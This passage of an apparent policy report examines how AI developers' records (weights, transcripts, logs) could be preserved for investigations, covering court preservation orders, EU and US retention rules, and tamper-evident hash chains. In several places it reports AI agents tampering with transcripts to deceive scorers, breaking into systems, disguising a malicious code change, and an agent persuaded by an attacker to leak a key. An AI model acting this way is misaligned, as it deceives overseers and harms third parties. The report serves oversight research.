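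OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman posted in April 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians. This is an archival reason to keep the weights, but the plan covered only one model. Anthropic made a broader promise to preserve model weights that November. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

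The promise has gaps that matter to investigators. It does not clearly cover intermediate checkpoints, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that entered a third party's system in January 2026, or research models that few people use. It does not mention the software and environments needed to repeat a test. It also lasts only as long as the company, whereas archivists plan for records to outlast their creator.

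### Conversations that users want deleted

Archives can often protect privacy and still preserve records by closing them for a time. The US government, for instance, keeps individual census returns closed for 72 years. This is a good model for transcripts that a developer has a right to keep, but it doesn't help a user who has deleted a conversation and expects it to be gone. In the EU, as Tonkin and Tourte note, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data.

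A court may want the same conversations kept. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar cases. Conversations with ChatGPT could show how often it reproduced the articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything. She asked instead whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it had not said whether it would take such steps without a court order.

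Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that this included temporary chats, and answers to paying customers' software that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The court soon declined to reconsider. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that the court thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

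OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

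The two sides then fought over who could read the logs. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million with personal details removed. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI later objected to giving the publishers all 20 million conversations and to a second order to give them to authors who were also suing. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in favour of the publishers in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's view that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

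Removing personal details can ruin a record. OpenAI's first version of the sample contained 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions the following month.

In July 2026, the news publishers suing OpenAI moved for sanctions, alleging that it had kept deleting conversations after the May order. They said that more than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for the sample had disappeared and that OpenAI had to substitute others. They also alleged that OpenAI had made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable by compressing them, and had misled the court about its ability to search. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to rewrite history and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*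 (2026).

Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, when she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

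Closure therefore needs to begin much earlier than in an archive. A developer could remove names and addresses when it captures a conversation, and replace each account name with a code that stays the same across sessions. Investigators could then follow one account's activity without knowing whose it was. The developer would keep the list linking codes to accounts separately, under stricter control, and delete it when the conversations expire.

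### Zero retention and Anthropic's change of policy

Some business customers avoid the problem by having the developer agree not to store their conversations. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes such an arrangement for its coding tool, Claude Code. The company does not store prompts and answers after processing them, except where needed to obey the law or combat misuse. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so an investigator might find an alert without the conversation that caused it, the reverse of the gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms.

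In June 2026, Anthropic suspended zero retention for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a 30-day period for prompts and answers, with longer storage for conversations that Anthropic's systems flag or that the law requires it to keep. Anthropic said it made the change because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. Each time an approved reviewer opened one, a log that reviewers could not alter recorded the access.

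Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported in September that some companies had limited which models their staff could use and for which tasks. That month, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a different arrangement, developed with more than 100 customers. A customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends alerts to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

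Anthropic planned to phase in a new system from the autumn. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*, customers set their own retention rules under this system, and OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Until Anthropic's system was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | For how long |
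|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | The customer, if it makes its own copy | The customer decides |
| 30-day rule of June 2026 | Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | 30 days, with exceptions |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer decides |

The new system meets a need, since a bank may be unable to let outsiders read information about its clients. But if an attack passed through five customers' accounts, an investigator might have to approach five companies, each with its own retention period. If a customer's staff had misused the model, that customer would also control much of the evidence. Archivists can describe records scattered among several holders, as the Australian series system does, but a description can't recover records that a holder has deleted. Archival practice can't preserve these records unless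 the contract sets a minimum retention period and requires the customer to suspend deletion after an incident.

### Training data and copyright

Keeping training data can itself create a legal risk. In a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, a form of copying that US law permits, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy its pirated copies.

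OpenAI has faced complaints about destroying such data. According to the News Plaintiffs' motion, another group planned its own motion over the loss of material related to books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated data could expose it to billions of dollars in damages if they show that it knowingly broke the law. Rijo reports that the news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works. A developer with pirated data may therefore face claims whether it keeps or deletes it.

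Archives normally try to keep the original, but a developer that has to delete a dataset can still keep a list of its files, their sources and their digital fingerprints. An investigator with an exact copy of a book file could then check whether it had been in the dataset. A list of web addresses is much weaker evidence, because the content at those addresses may change or disappear. Tonkin and Tourte describe a similar problem with collections of social media posts, which researchers share as lists of message numbers. They report that each copy rebuilt from such a list differs slightly because people have since deleted their accounts or made them private.

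A developer that still has the data could copy the archive's reading room, where people consult material under supervision without taking it away. OpenAI set up something similar for the publishers, a tightly controlled computer system in a single room in San Francisco. The News Plaintiffs say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI's engineers later erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one machine. A reading room works because its staff have no stake in what readers find, and a company under investigation can't provide staff with that independence.

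### Records that are dangerous to hold

National archives already use security clearances and locked rooms to protect dangerous records, such as classified papers on weapons, and these methods also suit AI developers. However, archivists usually guard against loss by keeping several copies in different places, as in Stanford's LOCKSS preservation programme, whose name stands for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe".

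Each copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. If each storage site independently has a 1% chance a year of losing its copy and a 1% chance of having it stolen, three sites have a one-in-a-million chance of losing every copy in a year, but about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99³) of at least one theft. Nobody can recall stolen weights once a thief has published them, and further training can remove a model's safeguards. The archival rule of keeping many copies therefore needs changing for weights. A developer could encrypt each copy and divide the key among five people, so that any three of them together can decrypt the copies. If three parts of the key were lost, however, no copy could be decrypted.

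Some transcripts are hazardous too. An agent's log may contain a working attack on a company's software, or a password that still opens its systems. Cutting the password out would damage the transcript's integrity, so it is usually better for the company to change its password. Instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous much longer. The developer should seal those passages and give most readers a redacted copy, as archives do with secret papers.

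Outside organisations that hold AI companies' confidential material are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had persuaded one of its AI agents to reveal a key for using a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR did not notice the extra activity because it was accustomed to running large experiments. The report describes stolen computing time, but an intruder who reached a store of transcripts or weights could do much more harm.

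### Records needed within days

People may need AI developers' records much sooner than archives usually make their holdings available. British government departments generally transfer records selected for preservation by the time these are 20 years old, and readers may wait longer for a catalogue. METR's team, in contrast, started work nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

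Some evidence disappears within hours. The cockpit voice recorder on the Boeing 737-9 that lost its door plug kept only the latest two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. Computer forensic investigators try to avoid this by copying the most short-lived evidence first. For an AI incident, that would mean copying the working memory and files of any environment still running, then logs that the system overwrites within hours, then the checkpoints and approvals.

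Preparing files for outsiders takes longer than retrieving them, even from slow storage. Amazon's Deep Archive normally returns files within 12 hours. In the New York Times case, OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco estimated that removing personal details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. The publishers first asked for ChatGPT's outputs in May 2024 and received a usable sample in January 2026. Legal disputes caused much of that delay, but OpenAI also had to build part of the process after the request arrived.

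Developers can expect such requests to recur. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's May 2026 survey of internal AI agents, to which four developers contributed, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The life-cycle model is too slow for such cases, because archivists would start work long after the investigators. A company could test its readiness by timing how long staff take to produce the transcript, network log, checkpoint and name of the test's approver for a randomly chosen old run. If they take three weeks, the company can fix the problem before an incident.

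### Records that the system under investigation wrote

Jenkinson trusted records that were not written for someone to judge later, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer to read their transcripts. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. In one test of a tampering method, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

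In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about tampering was always about deceiving the scorer, never people. The agents also showed little tendency to falsify their chain of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If so, Jenkinson's principle still applies to the parts of a record that a model does not expect anyone to grade. If a developer began to grade those parts, the reasoning in them might look better but be less reliable as evidence.

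In 1681, the French monk Jean Mabillon published a method for detecting forged medieval charters by their handwriting, seals and standard phrases. Checking form in this way is less useful for logs, because a model can easily imitate the format. A better method, which still works for logs, is to compare the suspect document with a copy that the forger could not reach. Several agents realised that they could edit the logs in their own working environment, but concluded that the authoritative record was elsewhere.

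That separation may not last throughout an incident. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the contents, but could not rule it out. Archival custody normally begins when the creator hands the records over. If an agent can break into other systems, custody of its records needs to begin as each entry is made, in a store the agent cannot write to.

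Models also summarise other models' behaviour, and these summaries can mislead people even if every transcript is genuine. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change an innocent description. The agent that summarised this for METR did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second agent check the summary, and that agent replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR had no specific evidence that either summarising agent was deliberately misleading. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did this analysis, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

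An archivist's catalogue can also steer readers, but unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, the archivist has seldom taken part in the events in the files. A developer that uses AI to describe its transcripts should therefore name the model in each description and link every claim to the original passage. Investigators should also have a person, or a model from another developer, check a sample of the descriptions.

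## Legal duties to keep records

An AI developer that keeps the transcript of a safety test for a year usually does so by choice. Lawmakers have mostly required developers to publish safety plans, describe their tests and report serious incidents. These duties all produce summaries. A developer that publishes a score of 62% and deletes the transcripts the next day may have met its legal duty, but nobody can check the score. Duties to keep the underlying evidence are rarer, and several have not yet taken effect.

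### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI that controls safety in products such as medical devices. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, Article 12 lists the minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events to log.

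Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Under Article 18, providers must keep technical documentation, which describes how the system was designed, for ten years after the system goes on the market. This documentation may therefore last 20 times as long as the logs, which record what the system did. Each member state must also arrange for the documentation to stay available if the provider goes bankrupt.

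Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment did not change the retention periods.

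Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It also forbids them from altering the system in a way that could hinder a later investigation of the causes, unless they have told the authorities first. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

### General-purpose models

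Separate rules have applied to models such as Claude and GPT since 2 August 2025. Article 53 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, including the results of its evaluation, and to keep this documentation up to date. *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain, such as the reasons for key design choices and the provenance of the training data. For models that could cause harm on a very large scale, the annex also requires a detailed description of evaluation methods and results, but it does not mention transcripts.

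Article 53 sets no retention period, and a developer could keep its documentation up to date by overwriting the old version. Article 54 sets a retention period, but only for developers based outside the EU. They must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories must keep their model documentation for ten years after release. Signing is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

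Another chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, but the Code does not clearly apply the ten-year period to records of these decisions. A company may even wait to compile the decision records until the EU's AI Office asks for them. This rule is weak because the staff involved may have left by then and their messages may have been deleted.

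The Code's incident measures come closest to requiring signatories to keep the underlying evidence. Signatories must establish the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to it. They must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm; the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. They must also keep, for at least five years, all the relevant information they gather. This would presumably cover a transcript the company collected for its analysis, but not one it had deleted before noticing the incident.

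In 2026, the European Union also gave the AI Office the power to order companies to retain data and documents. This power covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and the Office can fine companies that disobey. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but companies may delete high-risk systems' logs after six months, so an order could easily come too late. It is also unclear whether the power covers internal tests, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release.

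### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the main rules come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to all three laws. The laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, which in California means models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

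SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. This rule preserves the document's full text but does not cover the transcripts behind it.

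The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the tests, and to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The 2026 amendment rewrote the Act to follow California's law, which has no such clause.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Developers must give the auditor all necessary materials,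 so they have a reason to keep some evidence from one audit to the next. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a developer whose framework never mentions transcripts has little reason to keep them.

Illinois penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts the Illinois limit at 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

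Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that the three states define a reportable incident identically and require a report to include little more than the incident's date and a brief summary. They doubt that the attack on Hugging Face qualified. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. None of the three laws appears to require a developer to keep the logs behind its report.

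The table lists the main retention duties, four of which had not started by December 2026.

| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | Minimum period | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs they control | 6 months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
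| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation, including evaluation results | None stated | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 54 | EU representatives of developers based elsewhere | A copy of that documentation | 10 years after release | 2 August 2025 |
| Code of Practice, evaluations | Signatories | Descriptions and results | 10 years after release | On signing |
| Code of Practice, serious incidents | Signatories | All relevant information gathered | 5 years | On signing |
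| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | As in California, under the shared template | 5 years | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Unredacted audit reports | Deployment plus 5 years | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

### Nuclear plants and stockbrokers

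Other industries have had to keep much more detailed evidence for decades. US nuclear plants follow Appendix B, a quality-assurance rule from 1970. Its Criterion XVII requires enough records to document activities that affect quality, including operating logs and the results of inspections, tests and audits. A test record must identify the person who recorded the data, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and the action taken on any fault. A spreadsheet cell containing only "62%" would meet almost none of these requirements. The company must also decide where to keep its records, how long to keep them, and who is responsible for them.

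NQA-1, an industry standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, separates lifetime records from nonpermanent ones. A lifetime record is one that would significantly help to show that the plant can operate safely, to repair or modify a part, or to find the cause of an accident, among other uses. The operator keeps it for as long as the part it covers is in the plant. NQA-1 also calls for keeping records either in a fire-resistant store or in two copies, far enough apart that one disaster would not destroy both.

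Under 10 CFR 50.71, if a nuclear regulation requires a record but gives no retention period, the operator must keep it until the regulator terminates the plant's licence, which may be more than 60 years after the plant opened. A similar default in the AI Act would have settled how long developers must keep their Article 53 documentation.

A record can be kept for decades and still be false. In 2016 the French company Areva disclosed irregularities in the manufacturing files for about 400 parts made since 1965 at its forge in Le Creusot. About 50 of the parts were in working French reactors. Some of the files had missing or altered test results, which reviewers could discover decades later because the forge still had its old paperwork.

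The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also regulates how stockbrokers store their records. Its Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep trading ledgers for six years and business communications, including internal messages, for three. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to keep the chat messages in which its staff argued over a release.

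From 1997, broker-dealers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). In 2022 the SEC added the option of using an ordinary system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, identifies the person responsible where there is one, and can recreate the original record. If an engineer corrected a test score from 62% to 26%, a WORM system would keep the correction as a second record alongside the first. An audit-trail system might display only the new score, but an inspector could recover the old one and see who changed it and when.

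Transcripts of internal tests would suit either a WORM store or an audit-trail system. Users' conversations are harder to keep in a WORM store, because the company cannot erase one person's conversation before the retention period ends. The audit-trail option does not solve this, since it requires the company to be able to recreate what someone deleted.

The SEC can punish a firm for missing records even if nobody has sued. In September 2022, 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion because employees had discussed business by text on their own phones and the firms had not kept the messages. Google, in contrast, was sanctioned for deleting chats only because it was already in litigation.

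### Legal holds and lost evidence

A company in the United States may have to keep evidence even if no statute sets a retention period. Once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records. It normally does this with a legal hold, an instruction to staff and system administrators to stop deleting those records. A letter from a victim's lawyer would usually trigger the duty, and the company's own discovery that its agent had broken into someone else's system probably would too. A judge can also order preservation, as happened in the New York Times case against OpenAI.

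Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its current form since 2015, governs what happens when a company loses electronic evidence. It applies only if the company should have preserved the evidence for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The harshest penalties require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and even gross negligence is not enough. If the court finds such intent, it can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against the company.

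Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files on 1 March, and the developer's software erases agent logs after 30 days. The customer's lawyer writes to the developer on 10 March, but nobody changes the setting, and the software erases the log on 31 March. The developer has probably failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the log. If the customer has a full copy, Rule 37(e) provides no penalty. If there is no copy, the judge might let the customer present evidence about the loss to the jury. If an email shows that a manager left the setting on so that the log would be erased, the judge could tell the jury to presume that the log would have hurt the developer's case. But if the lawyer had first written on 10 April, and the developer had no earlier reason to expect a claim, it would face no penalty under the rule.

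### The FTC's demands

In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating AI developers. Deutscher (2026) reported in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* at the end of September that the agency was drafting civil investigative demands, formal requests for information about a possible violation. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed sending demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

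Under the FTC's standard form, the recipient must suspend routine destruction of anything relevant to the investigation, including material that another company holds. If the 2026 demands follow that form, Anthropic and OpenAI have to switch off automatic deletion for transcripts of known incidents, alerts from their monitors and related staff messages. They would also need to contact the outside companies that run their tests. METR may have to keep its own copies, since Deutscher reports that the FTC was expected to scrutinise METR too. A company can contest a demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce one. But anyone who knowingly destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison.

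Some of the relevant records pose a privacy problem. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had taken ChatGPT users' images from a training dataset and posted them on other companies' websites at least 53 times. The users presumably want OpenAI to delete the images everywhere, but the dataset is evidence of where the agents found them. OpenAI could keep one sealed copy that neither its models nor most of its staff can open, and remove the images from the working dataset.

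The FTC may itself eventually require deletion. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models built with users' photos. A similar order could force an AI developer to destroy a checkpoint that another investigator still needed, so the agency would have to consider other investigations before setting a deadline for deletion.

### One transcript from January 2026

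In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system, and Anthropic did not notice until August. The incident is a good test of these rules. If Anthropic had deleted all its evaluation transcripts after 30 days, those from January would have been gone by the time it noticed.

Anthropic would probably have broken no law by deleting the transcripts. The AI Act's logging rules had not yet taken effect, and they cover high-risk systems rather than tests of a general-purpose model. Article 53 and the Code of Practice required descriptions and results of evaluations, which a company can write without keeping every transcript. SB 53 was in force, but even if the model was large enough to be covered, the statute required developers to keep only the redacted parts of published documents. Anthropic had no reason to expect a lawsuit over an incident it did not know about, so it had no duty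 to issue a legal hold.

Several duties could have applied once Anthropic discovered the incident in August. If the incident was serious enough under the Code, Anthropic had a five-year duty to keep the information it gathered. The third party might sue, which was a reason for a legal hold, and the FTC's demands followed in the autumn. These duties would probably have protected the transcript well beyond January 2027, but only because it still existed in August.

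The laws due to start in 2027 and 2028 might not change the result for a similar run. New York's original clause would have required developers to keep details of the test and its results, though perhaps not the full transcript. A rule like the nuclear one would be more likely to cover the transcript, because it is a test record that could help explain an accident.

### Whether developers need a retention law

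That gap is the main argument for a specific law. Arnold and Llerena list questions that officials should be able to ask after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, such as how the developer secured the test environment, what prompts the agents received, and whether anyone had seen similar incidents. They recommend giving agencies investigative powers to get answers, but those powers would achieve little if the developer had already deleted the records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, which also depends on the evidence surviving long enough for someone to check it.

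A law would also help careful companies. A developer that keeps its transcripts may find and disclose the kind of incidents that a competitor never learns about because it deletes its transcripts after 30 days. The careful developer then draws criticism, while the competitor appears to have a clean record.

Developers have argued for narrow duties to report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns that overly broad reporting rules could bury serious incidents among trivial ones. This is a good argument for limiting reports, which officials have to read, but a much weaker one for limiting retention, because nobody needs to read a stored transcript until there is a reason to.

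Privacy and theft are more serious objections, particularly to a law requiring developers to keep all their users' conversations for years. A law limited to internal tests would avoid much of the privacy problem, though the test transcripts might still contain working attacks that the developer would have to secure.

A duty to keep evaluation transcripts could also lead developers to test less, unless the law required a minimum set of evaluations. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect when a reporting duty applies only if a company assesses its risks, because the company then has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it badly.

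Technical requirements can become outdated. The SEC's write-once, read-many (WORM) storage rule was in place for 25 years before the agency accepted audit trails. Legislators could avoid this by setting the purpose of the records and the retention period, and leaving the storage format to an agency. Another state law would add to what Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork", although a developer can usually satisfy several minimum retention periods by keeping records for the longest one.

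A narrow law seems worth these costs. It could require large developers to keep the full transcript, model identifier, test version and network logs of every safety evaluation for a fixed period, and to suspend deletion when they find an incident. If incidents take an average of 210 days to discover, about as long as Anthropic's did, and an undiscovered incident is equally likely to surface on any given day, then keeping records for six months would preserve the transcript until discovery in 58% of cases. Six months is the AI Act's minimum for logs of high-risk systems. One year would be long enough in 82% of cases and two years in 97%. Two years looks like a reasonable starting point, but the 210-day average rests on a single incident, so the agency should revise the period as developers report more.

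## Who should hold the records, and how tampering can be detected

Even if a law made developers keep every test transcript for two years, a company under investigation would still hold its own transcripts. Its staff could alter them, and so could an agent that had broken into its servers. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the records to someone else or by storing them in a way that lets outsiders detect changes.

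### Custody and control

Jenkinson believed that a record could be trusted only if someone could prove that responsible custodians had held it continuously. Suppose an evaluation team passes a transcript to the infrastructure team, which passes it to the company archive, and each signs for it. An investigator can ask each custodian what they did with it. But if the transcript spent three months on a former contractor's laptop, nobody can vouch for that period, even if the file looks genuine.

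In 1981 the American archivist F. Gerald Ham wrote of a "post-custodial" era in which archivists would do more than look after what they physically held. Others applied the idea to electronic records, proposing to leave them with the organisations that had the machines to read them, while archivists set the rules and checked compliance. Australia's national archives tried this in the 1990s but returned to taking custody in 2000. Duranti opposed the approach, arguing that records need to be kept somewhere outside their creator's control.

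Post-custodial control suits model weights and very large logs, which few outsiders could store safely or run. But an outside archivist would need the power to approve deletions and inspect the storage without notice, and would have to be told of every move to a new system. Duranti's objection still applies to a company under investigation, because the company could edit its records between inspections instead of deleting them.

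### Four places to keep the records

| Holder | Independence | Security | Cost | Speed of access | Incentive to write candidly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own archive | Low | No extra copies to steal | Lowest | Hours | Good among colleagues, weaker if staff expect a lawsuit |
| Separate unit inside the company | Moderate, if it reports to the board | Few extra people with access | Low | Hours | Good, if managers can't see who raised a concern |
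| Independent third party | High, if it has many clients | A new target for thieves | Higher | Days, or hours under a good contract | Weaker, unless the contract limits who can read the records |
| Public body | Highest | A new target, but with state protection | High, mostly for staff | Slow at first | Weak without legal protection, possibly strong with it |

A company can improve on an ordinary archive at little cost by putting a separate unit in charge of the records. Only that unit's accounts would have permission to delete records, so the people who trained a model could no longer delete the records of it. But the unit's staff would still work for the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit departments too dependent to provide credible assurance by themselves, and the same reasoning applies to an internal archive.

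An outside archive could also depend financially on its clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An archive that served only leading AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven willing to pay. It could take clients from other industries, or all developers could pay into a common fund.

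The main objection to having a third party hold the records is the risk of theft. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. A thief who broke into an organisation with that much access could learn about four developers at once.

A public body can outlive the companies whose records it holds, and a legislature can give it the power to demand more records. But it may also have to disclose what it receives. Title 49 of the US Code requires the National Transportation Safety Board to give copies of its records to anyone who asks, with exceptions including trade secrets and cockpit recordings. A public archive of AI records would need similar exceptions before developers trusted it with transcripts from unreleased models.

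The best arrangement probably depends on the type of record. Bulky transcripts and weights can stay with the developer, under a separate unit that controls deletion. An outside archive can hold copies of the small records that matter most, such as release decisions and the evaluations behind them, and hand them over after an incident, a court order or a bankruptcy. This resembles the existing practice of software escrow, in which a third party keeps a program's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier fails. For everything else, the outside archive needs only enough information to detect changes.

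### A chain of four records

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same one under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. A hash chain links the fingerprints:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

Here r_i is record number *i*, H is the hash function, and || means "followed by". Each hash therefore covers the current record and, through the previous hash, every earlier record.

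The example below uses a toy hash function that anyone can check with a calculator. The function joins the previous hash and the new record into one number, squares it, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The records are four scores from a safety test, and the starting hash is 0. For record 3, the previous hash is 23 and the score is 62, so the number is 2362. Its square is 5,579,044, which leaves a remainder of 829.

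| Record | Original score | Original hash | Score after tampering | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
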